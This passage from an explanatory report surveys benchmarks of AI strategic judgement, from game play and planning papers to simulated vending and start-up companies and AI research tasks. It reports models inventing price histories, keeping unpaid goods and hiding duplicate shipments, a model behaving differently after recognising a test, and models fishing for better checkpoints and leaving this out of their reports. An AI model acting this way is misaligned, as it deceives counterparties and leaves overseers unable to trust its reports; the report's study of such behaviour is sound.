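| GLM-4.6 | 71% | 75% |

The "Thinking" models reason at length before they act, and the "Instruct" models answer more directly. Long reasoning was a great advantage when time was unlimited. Kimi-K2-Thinking won every pairing, and in one case it concentrated three units' fire on a valuable target while ignoring closer but less dangerous enemies. In real-time play, it came second to last. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the opponents differed, but that probably doesn't explain so large a reversal.

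Much of what *Beyond Scaling* calls a gap between strategy and execution is due to delay. GLM-4.6 did well in both modes, which the paper attributes partly to the fast computers that ran it. If faster hardware can close the gap, the slow models may be capable of carrying out their plans, and the result is only modest evidence that strategy and execution are separate abilities. STAR also had no human players, so it can't show whether any model is better or worse than people. The models it tested are well behind the best models of late 2026.

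### What games supply

Most real decisions lack four conditions that made success in these games possible:

- A fixed goal. AlphaZero's training needed only one number at the end of each game, and nobody had to ask whether winning was worth the effort.
- Known rules that stay the same. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. But Scharre reports that engineers had to modify the model each time the game's developer changed the game. When an audience gave it an unusually poor team, it kept using its familiar tactics, which no longer suited the characters.
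- A perfect simulator. A simulated game of Go is simply a game of Go, but a simulated dogfight leaves things out. DARPA's programme manager suggested in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) that the winning agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact".
- Millions of cheap trials, each with a clear result. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate AlphaZero's practice games. Trials with human partners are much slower and more expensive, which is one reason Cicero had to learn from existing records.

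Unlike a player in a game with a fixed goal, a laboratory choosing its next research programme has to decide what would count as success. Other laboratories change the field while it works, and it cannot simulate what it would have discovered on a different path. It may get one trial in five years, and experts may still dispute the result. Reinforcement learning therefore has much less feedback to learn from than it does in games.

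Proving a stated theorem is much closer to Go. The goal and the rules are fixed, and a proof checker can mark each of millions of attempts as valid or invalid. Simulated companies fall somewhere in between. They have a score and allow repeated trials, but only because they leave out much of what makes a real company hard to run.

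## Long-range planning and simulated companies

Running a company means spending money now for returns that may come months later. An agent that always takes the action with the best immediate result will do this badly, even if it understands the current situation accurately.

### Why the best next step can be wrong

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which pays 5 now and nothing later, and option B, which pays 1 now and 20 later. An agent that compares only the immediate payments chooses A and ends up with 5. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses B and ends up with 21. More careful reasoning about the immediate payments wouldn't help the first agent, because it already has them right.

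Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that language model agents often choose like the first agent. On their account, an agent that reasons step by step gives each possible action a in its current situation s a score u(s, a), then takes the action with the highest score. Nothing ensures that the score reflects later consequences. They prove three results about agents of this kind:

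- Whenever the score prefers one action to another, there is some environment in which the agent earns nothing while the best plan earns any amount you like. It is enough to put a dead end behind the preferred action and a large reward behind the other.
- Keeping several candidate plans doesn't remove the problem. Beam search, for example, keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial plans. If a third option paid 4 now and nothing later, an agent that kept two plans would keep the 5 and the 4, and would drop option B before it ever saw the 20.
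- In some environments where every such agent earns nothing, a single step of lookahead is enough to find the best plan.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often ordinary tasks contain such traps. Lookahead has the same weakness when a reward lies beyond the steps it covers. If B's 20 arrived one step later, an agent that looked only one step ahead would see 1 + 0 and choose A.

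Wang and colleagues tested agents on questions whose answers lie several links away in a network of facts. To find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, an agent has to move from the film to the director, then to the city. The network always contained a path to the answer. The researchers kept the language model and its scoring the same and changed only how the agent chose its moves. They also built traps, links that looked best at the first step but led away from the answer.

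| Method | Chose a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next step | 56% | 1.6 | 5% |
| Beam search | 72% | 2.0 | 11% |
| Lookahead | 24% | 2.8 | 22% |
| FLARE | 18% | 3.2 | 30% |

The first move mattered most. All the methods compared did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when the forced first move was the trap.

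FLARE is the paper's remedy. At each decision it works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a few possible actions, and FLARE simulates what would follow, normally up to three steps ahead.
2. The model compares the simulated futures and scores them.
3. FLARE passes each score back to all the actions that led to that future.
4. The agent takes only the first action of the best plan, then repeats the whole process from its new position.

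FLARE decides which action to simulate next by picking the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in the simulations so far, N(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through situation s, and N(s, a) is the number of those that took action a. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, which is large for actions the search has rarely tried, so the search can return to an action that scored poorly at first. The tree search is much like AlphaZero's, except that a general language model scores the futures. Committing to one action at a time limits the damage when a score is wrong.

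FLARE raised average accuracy from 60% to 72% on the hardest of three sets of questions, and by 11 or 12 percentage points on the other two. On the hardest set, a small Llama model with FLARE scored 74% in one of the two agent frameworks, while the much larger GPT-4o, choosing step by step, scored 69%. In the other framework, both scored 58%.

The paper concludes that better reasoning can't replace explicit planning, but one of its results casts doubt on this. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to think before acting and used no external search. Training can apparently give a model much of what FLARE adds. The models in the main experiments date from 2024, and current reasoning models are more like the trained model than like an agent that simply picks the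 best next step. FLARE also needs a way to simulate the results of an action, which is easy in a network of facts but not in a market.

### Choosing a plan and following it

An agent with a good plan can still fail by not following it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, separated the two problems in September. Before each task, a model declared one of four ways of planning:

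- a fixed plan that it writes in advance
- a plan that it revises after each step
- a set of subgoals that it hands to separate workers
- a search, in which it tries several plans and a judge picks the best attempt.

In one condition, the researchers put the plan in the agent's prompt and let it act one step at a time. In another, software made the agent work in the way it had declared. They tested three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4) on household tasks, software repairs and two sets of web-browsing tasks.

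When the plan was only in the prompt, agents usually strayed from it. They carried out the declared steps in order in 22–45% of runs for eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and in 12% for the ninth. These figures exclude WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark where agents did better. Agents followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but to almost none with eight or more. The exact rates are uncertain because two people who checked 100 runs often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan.

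DeepSeek's success rates show how much each problem cost.

| Benchmark | Plan in the prompt only | Model's chosen mode, enforced | Best single mode, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 48% | 72% | 92% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Making the model use the method it chose helped a lot on household tasks, a little on software and not at all on WebArena. The last column shows how much it lost by choosing badly. It would have done much better on household tasks and WebArena if it had always used search. Search takes more computation because it tries several plans, but the extra attempts don't fully explain its advantage. On household tasks, search still beat three ordinary attempts with the same judge by 12–38 percentage points, depending on the model.

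Oota and colleagues also compared the models' choices with a policy that used each mode equally often but ignored the task. The models did not reliably do better, but they had little to gain from matching the mode to the task. On three of the benchmarks, a perfect choice for every task would have beaten repeated attempts with the best single mode by at most three percentage points. Their clearer failure was not settling on the mode that worked best overall, though they had no record of earlier results to learn from. Giving DeepSeek a few examples raised its success on household tasks by up to 16 points but helped much less elsewhere.

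The agent failed both at picking a plan and at following it, and how much each failure mattered depended on the task. The study had no human baseline. It also gave the agent its goal every time, so it is evidence about planning, not about whether models choose worthwhile goals. A language model's ratings of plan quality were almost unrelated to whether the plan succeeded, so such ratings may be a poor way to grade written strategies.

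### Vending machines

Simulated companies add money, rivals and long delays. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a vending machine to run. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives them a start-up that does contract work, and *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives them a company that sells software subscriptions.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | YC-Bench | CEO-Bench |
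|---|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $500 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Simulated time | One year | One year | 500 days |
| Goal given to the agent | Make as much money as possible | Maximise funds and prestige, avoid bankruptcy | Maximise final cash |
| Measured human baseline | None | None | None |

Because the goal is fixed, none of these tests can show whether a model would choose a good one. They do test two other parts of strategic judgement, dividing resources and deciding when to change course. Without human players, they can rank models but can't show whether any model is better or worse than people.

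The original Vending-Bench mainly showed how easily models lost track of what they were doing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into what Backlund and Petersson call "meltdown" loops, from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a lack of memory probably wasn't the cause.

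In the current version, agents find suppliers and negotiate with them by email. Some suppliers cheat or go out of business, deliveries fail, and customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra leads the results that Andon Labs, the company behind the test, posts on its *Vending-Bench 2* page. It turned $500 into an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second at $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, which averaged $11,182.

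Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* concludes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance, since Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. But the $63,000 is a calculation (roughly $206 a day for 302 days), not the result of a person playing under the same conditions. It shows that the models could make much more money, but people might fall just as far short of the estimate.

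Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on general benchmarks, ranked only 12th in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, relays Andon's explanation that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about how the simulator sets demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it did not get wholesale prices. A model may trade differently with suppliers it treats as fake than with ones it treats as real, so its score is a poor guide to how it would run an actual business.

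High scores are also an imperfect sign of good judgement, because they measure only money. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. Real suppliers might sue or stop delivering. Someone with good judgement would weigh those risks and consider whether the conduct was acceptable at all.

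### Rules that agents write and then ignore

Success in YC-Bench depends more on learning from experience. The agent has eight employees and picks jobs from a marketplace. About a third of clients are dishonest. Once the agent accepts their job, the amount of work at least triples, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Missing it costs 35% of the advertised fee. These clients offer good money, so an agent that simply takes the best-paid job is likely to end up working for them. Repeated jobs for the same honest client can halve the work each one takes. The agent sees only its last 20 turns and has to use a notebook to keep track of anything older.

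He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each in April. Only three consistently finished above the starting $200,000: Claude Opus 4.6 with an average of $1.27 million, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Two others made a profit on average, and seven lost money. Some models with similar scores on standard benchmarks finished with very different amounts of money, which suggests that those benchmarks don't measure something that matters in this test.

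The most common failure was not recognising dishonest clients, which accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. Half the models accepted jobs from these clients more often than they would have by choosing at random. In two-thirds of runs, the agent never wrote down which clients to avoid. The three best models detected that the amount of work had grown after they accepted a job, and wrote themselves rules against working for those clients again.

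Models didn't always act on what they wrote down. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn and averaged seven at once. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution, but their prompt told every model to run several jobs at once when possible, so Sonnet may partly have been following the prompt instead of its own rule. Grok 4.20 is a clearer case. It recorded that its money was running out, then accepted a job from a client whose earlier jobs had all failed.

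The prompt also set out a routine for every turn, from browsing the market to advancing the clock. YC-Bench therefore tests how well a model chooses clients and assigns staff within a given routine more than whether it can devise its own.

### Hidden customers and late returns

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a simulated company by writing programs that query the company's databases and control prices, advertising, research and more. The company can sell to 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which the agent cannot see and has to infer from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. Advertising costs money immediately, while revenue arrives with each billing cycle. Research takes days or weeks and may yield less than hoped. Competitors keep raising customers' expectations.

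Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Final cash in best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |

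Only the first three models finished above $1 million in their best run. Best runs overstate the performance of a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs.

A simple set of rules, with no language model, beat all the models. It kept prices fixed, focused on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. But Chen and colleagues found the best settings for the rules by trying many combinations in the simulator, while each model had to learn about the market during its run. The comparison shows that a good, simple strategy existed and no model found it, but not that rules would beat the models at a company nobody had simulated.

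The better models looked ahead. Late in its best run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a program that projected its cash to the end of the run under several assumptions about how many customers would leave, including one in which most of them left. Opus 4.8 used past cancellations to forecast the following week's revenue. In the first weeks, both predicted their cash four weeks ahead far more accurately than three of the weakest models did. These agents built their own lookahead without FLARE, which counts against applying the step-by-step argument to current agents.

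The long time horizon may not be the main difficulty either. In a 50-day version of the simulation, none of the tested models finished above its starting cash. That could mean the models coordinate many decisions badly even over a short period, though 50 days may also be too short for early spending to pay off. Removing competitors made the task much easier.

The fixed goal was to maximize cash on day 500, so winding down the company made sense. In their best runs, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. Most owners would rather have both the cash and the customers, but the test doesn't measure whether a model would recognize that.

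Results also depended heavily on the scaffold. The researchers' own simple scaffold cleared the agent's history at the start of each simulated week, keeping only its instructions and a memory file it could edit. Claude Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex. Both products are built for programmers, and agents took far fewer turns per simulated day in them. Chen and colleagues suspect that prompts written for software engineering caused the difference. In YC-Bench, letting agents see 30 past turns instead of 20 more than doubled GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds but made GPT-5.4 perform worse.

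A poor score can therefore reflect a scaffold that doesn't suit the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, names this as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems, because nobody knows how much of the ability to complete long tasks comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

### When nobody sets the goal

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, compared models with people on Back Bay Battery, a simulation from business-school courses in which the player manages a battery maker for up to eight years. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at first, but its sales fall around the fourth year. A newer technology needs years of research before it sells well. The player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget between the two technologies. Nobody tells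 the player whether to aim for profit, revenue or growth.

The score is the average of three results: total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the new technology. Each is scaled from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best. The researchers tested 21 proprietary and 13 open-source models, and compared them with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. To stop models from recalling published advice, they renamed the company, its products and its markets. Four of six models could explain how to win the simulation when given its real name, but none could when given the new one.

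Early models such as GPT-3.5 did much worse than the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, beat the student average. Performance then fell, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scoring below the students. The weaker models of 2025 tended to put almost everything into the old technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro's output justified one such decision as "preserving our limited capital for the core business".

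Whether this is poor judgement depends partly on the goal. The researchers left the goal open for the player but scored every run on profit and two other measures. A run with the highest profit and the worst result on the other two measures scores 0.33, while a run halfway up the scale on all three scores 0.5. GPT-5 and o3 made relatively high profits, and an owner who cared only about profit might have preferred them.

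But a different choice of goal doesn't fully explain the results. The standard version of the simulation dismisses managers for heavy losses or badly wrong sales forecasts, and some of the newer models were dismissed early. They did poorly on the new technology even in an easier version without dismissals. When the researchers told them to focus on that technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. The same instruction made o3-mini do much worse, because the model neglected the old business that paid for the research.

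The human comparison is useful but rough. The students spent one or two hours on the simulation outside class, during a course that covered the same dilemma, and some of the later students may have used AI despite instructions not to. They were well-trained beginners, and an experienced executive might do better. The newest models in the study are also a year old, so it doesn't show how today's models compare.

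Up to early 2025, models with higher scores on a science test also tended to do better in the simulation. Among the newest models in that comparison, the relationship reversed. This could be evidence that execution and judgement are different abilities, but it comes from a handful of models in one simulation with a debatable score.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, each AI agent thinks up a business, starts it for real and tries to earn more than its rivals. Profit is still the given goal, but choosing which business to start is much closer to strategic judgement than setting the price of a snack. In early December, a business called Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503. These losses don't yet show that the agents chose badly, because many human founders also lose money at first and the benchmark has no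 human founders with the same budget to compare them with.

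## Predicting results and choosing the next experiment

Most of the simulated companies had no human players. AI research allows better comparisons, because experts can attempt the same problem as a model on the same budget. Someone else still sets the goal, but the researcher has to decide which experiment to run with the next few hours of computing time and how to interpret the result. Choosing an experiment depends on a guess about what each one would show.

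### Guessing which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, compared models with experts at predicting which of two competing ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas from conference papers. One pair, for example, was two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The right answer was the idea that won on more of the benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of the main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the model couldn't simply recall the result.

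The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and added an agent that searched for relevant earlier papers. This system picked the better idea in 77% of the test pairs. For a human baseline, 25 researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) judged 45 of the pairs, with five people judging each pair.

| | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
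| Best expert on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | 29 | 64.4% |

Wen and colleagues describe this as beating the experts by a large margin, but the test is small. The system got seven more pairs right than the majority vote and only two more than the best experts, whom the researchers picked by their scores on these same pairs.

The experts' majority vote was no more accurate than chance, even though they spent nine minutes on each pair of ideas and two-thirds of them had published on the topic. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 69% expected if five people guessed at random. The experts therefore hardly shared an opinion about which ideas would work, at least from a written summary.

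Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 52%, and reasoning models such as o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, which may be unfair. Each model judged every pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and the researchers marked the pair wrong if the two answers conflicted. If a model gave conflicting answers on a fifth of the pairs, a score of 52% would mean it was right on 65% of the others. The human experts judged each pair only once, so they couldn't lose points this way.

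Training on outcomes helped a great deal, but training the model on its own written reasoning didn't help. The resulting system picks a winner without giving reasons, so it could be relying on superficial features. Wen and colleagues tested for this in several ways, such as adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea, and found only slight biases. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and an existing method. Expert researchers had already carried out the unpublished ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system got 21 comparisons right, while guessing would get 16 or 17.

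These models are old, but specialised training still seems to matter. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results matched or outperformed frontier models on a similar task.

### Good forecasts and good decisions

Forecasters of elections, prices and other events usually give probabilities instead of picking one outcome. Tests such as ForecastBench grade these probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Suppose a model gives a new training method an 80% chance of beating the old one. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the new method wins and 0.8² = 0.64 if it loses. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Wen and colleagues cite a language model system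 from 2024 that reached human level at this kind of forecasting with the same combination of search and training on past questions.

A good forecaster can still choose experiments poorly. Suppose there is time for only one of two experiments. Adjusting a setting has a 90% chance of raising the score by one point, and a new method has a 20% chance of raising it by ten. A forecaster might know both probabilities exactly and still choose the adjustment because it is more likely to work, even though its average gain is 0.9 points and the new method's is 2. The Brier score measures only how accurate the probabilities are, so it doesn't reflect this mistake.

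A researcher who chose experiments to get good forecasting scores could end up running the least informative ones. If a forecaster's probability p is exactly right, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is p(1 − p). This is 0.09 for an experiment with a 90% chance of success and 0.25 for one with even odds. But if the only question is whether a method works, the experiment with even odds teaches the most, because its result is hardest to predict.

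Forecasting tests also provide the ideas to choose from, whereas a researcher has to think of them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* acknowledges that its experiments don't yet show how useful such a forecaster would be for shortlisting ideas.

*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn, tested how well models predict results and choose experiments. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier results from the same run. The researchers divided each error by the typical change between experiments in that run, so if scores usually moved by 0.02, a prediction that was off by 0.01 counted as an error of 0.5. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation between identical runs keeps the average from falling below about 0.21. The best models' error is roughly halfway between the two and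 has fallen by only about 0.05 a year. Models have improved much faster at choosing experiments.

### Forty hours on one processor

TasteVal's main test has eight tasks in AI development, each with a score to maximise. A participant has 120 hours overall and can use one H100, a processor widely used for AI, for up to 40 of them. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models can't be trained on them, but they published one they decided not to use.

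In that task, the participant selects 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection and measures how well the model predicts good text in each language. All nine languages count equally, but the pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. Equal shares would be 55.5 million tokens each, so the Zulu text would have to repeat more than four times. The participant has to find out whether this repetition is better than giving Zulu a smaller share, and how much effort to put into filtering out menus and spam, with each attempt using up part of the 40 hours.

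Participants describe experiments and interpret the reports, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Nobody tells this agent whether a person or a model is directing it. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had 4 to 16 paid hours to read the relevant research before they started, and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. This baseline is more demanding than an average expert's result, but the best of two or three people is unlikely to be the best in the world.

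To calculate a model's efficiency, Jaffe and Sherburn compare its run with the expert's at the lower of the two final scores:

efficiency = expert's hours to reach that score / model's hours to reach that score

The run with the lower final score counts as having used all 40 hours. Two invented cases illustrate this, on a scale where 0 is the score of a weak starting solution and 1 is the score of the expert's final result.

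| Model's final score | Score used for comparison | Expert's hours | Model's hours | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |

Each model attempts each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the results, so a model with an efficiency of 4 on one task and ¼ on another averages 1. Once a model passes the expert's final score, the formula doesn't count any further improvement. They therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then multiply the result by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts.

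Claude Opus 5.5 has an efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is probably better than the best expert attempts, but it is hard to say by how much. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes the result. Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 1.7, Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 and GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 0.03. Opus 4.8 did about as well when it also wrote its own code, at 0.80. Runs cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

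The best models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach a given result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. The two rates can differ because progress slows down within a run. If an expert takes 20 hours to make nine-tenths of the total improvement and another 20 hours to make the last tenth, a model that is slightly better at every stage could reach the expert's final score in half the time without finishing far ahead of the expert.

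### Noise and new ideas

The experts remained better at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

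More thinking between experiments may help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its efficiency rose by 38%, but the confidence interval includes no improvement. The total cost rose by 53%.

Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5.0 to classify 540 of the models' final solutions by whether they tuned a known method, combined several, modified one or introduced something new. None introduced anything new, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts introduced nothing new either, with 20% of their solutions tuning a known method, 72% combining several and 8% modifying one. TasteVal can't show that people are more inventive than models, because existing ideas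 were apparently enough to win in forty hours on a single processor.

The tasks are also unusually convenient, since scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. On four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method, so models had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts didn't attempt this version, and their performance might also have fallen if they had. TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of problem.

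### Where researchers took a detour

Real research sessions rarely have a clear score. Anthropic tested its models on records of its own researchers working with Claude from January to March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments where a researcher went in an unproductive direction before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and had each model propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

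The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's (November 2025) step 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's (April 2026) 64% of the time. All the models faced the same moments, so the rise is reasonable evidence that the newer model gives better advice in difficult situations.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had made a poor decision, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. Suppose a researcher and a model each choose well in 80% of situations, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a sample of only the researcher's mistakes, the model would still choose well 80% of the time, so it would look far superior even though the two are equally good. The sample leaves out the situations where the researcher chose well and the model could at best match them.

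Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, to check whether the judge simply favoured AI. It evidently didn't, as it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The result also shows how much the models' score depends on which moments are chosen. If the 20% applied to Mythos Preview and every decision was either a detour or a strong move, about 68% of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours for the judge to prefer the model half the time overall. That share seems far too high for experienced staff.

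The 20% figure doesn't come from a like-for-like comparison either. A model that proposes the same strong next step as the researcher can't do better than the researcher, so some of the remaining 80% may be ties. In both samples, nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge knew the result of the researcher's choice but had to guess the result of the model's. A fairer test would pick moments at random and carry out both suggestions for a few hours.

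### Inventing a training method

In October, Epoch AI set a harder problem, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training, and to beat a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on one processor) and no internet access.

For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced in January, after these models' knowledge cutoff. In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model gets only a score for each attempt. SDPO also uses feedback that explains a failure, such as an error message. A model that can see this feedback has a better idea of what it should have written, and training moves the model towards those better-informed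 answers. This gives it guidance on each part of its answer without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

Neither model found a method comparable to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and counting only the parts that followed the rules, it achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

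Both models then made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that these runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report. If scores have a standard deviation of one point between identical runs, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the new method does nothing. Fable 5.1 might have neglected repeated experiments in TasteVal by honest mistake, but these transcripts showed that the models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. A laboratory that relied on such reports would put more money into methods that don't work.

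GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both had apparently memorised details of SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Fable 5.1's failure also looks like poor judgement about when to stop. Several failed experiments are a good reason to drop an unproven idea, but when a method has already worked for someone else, they more likely point to a mistake in the code.

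Epoch's test holds models to a high human standard. Epoch chose SDPO because it worked, and many human projects on training methods presumably produce nothing worth publishing. A model could therefore do much worse than SDPO's inventors and still be as good as a typical researcher with the same budget. Anthropic's test did the reverse by selecting moments when people had done badly.

### Laws of an invented world

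ARIA, a British research funding agency, invented the science for its tests so that, unlike Epoch, it didn't have to worry about what models remembered. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five virtual worlds, loosely based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. An AI system called Albert has up to 24 hours to discover them with simulated instruments.

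Albert divides the work among several agents. The Theorist proposes hypotheses, the Director chooses which one to test and when to stop, and the Technician runs the experiment. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, explain that this division often lets them tell whether a failure came from bad hypotheses, a poor choice of experiment or weak execution.

The June results varied by model and world. In the chemistry world, Albert found all five rules with GPT-5.5 in all the roles, but two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of the other three worlds. These figures come from each model's best of three runs, and Rowstron and Chadha didn't deduct points for false rules. A model that found three rules and invented two could therefore score the same as one that found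 three and stopped, though the second would be much more useful to a real laboratory. ARIA reports no human baseline, so the test shows that models can discover unfamiliar rules, but not how they compare with scientists.

In a second ARIA test, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material, and every measurement reduced its score. The measurements were noisy, but the final score depended on the material's true quality, so Albert had to judge whether a good reading was just luck. Letting it write its own programs or keep notes on strategy between runs helped surprisingly little. The programs were sometimes useful, but in some runs Albert spent most of its time debugging them.

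Newer models have also been tested with misleading tools. In his newsletter, Jack Clark describes a test in which an agent can design only four more experiments to measure how an unknown material conducts heat. The agent also has a simulator, which may leave out real effects such as heat escaping through the sides. When the simulator left out such effects, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting. Noticing that a simulator is wrong is an important part of deciding which results to trust, and at least the strongest models can now do it in a small, well-defined problem.

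### What separates the successes from the failures

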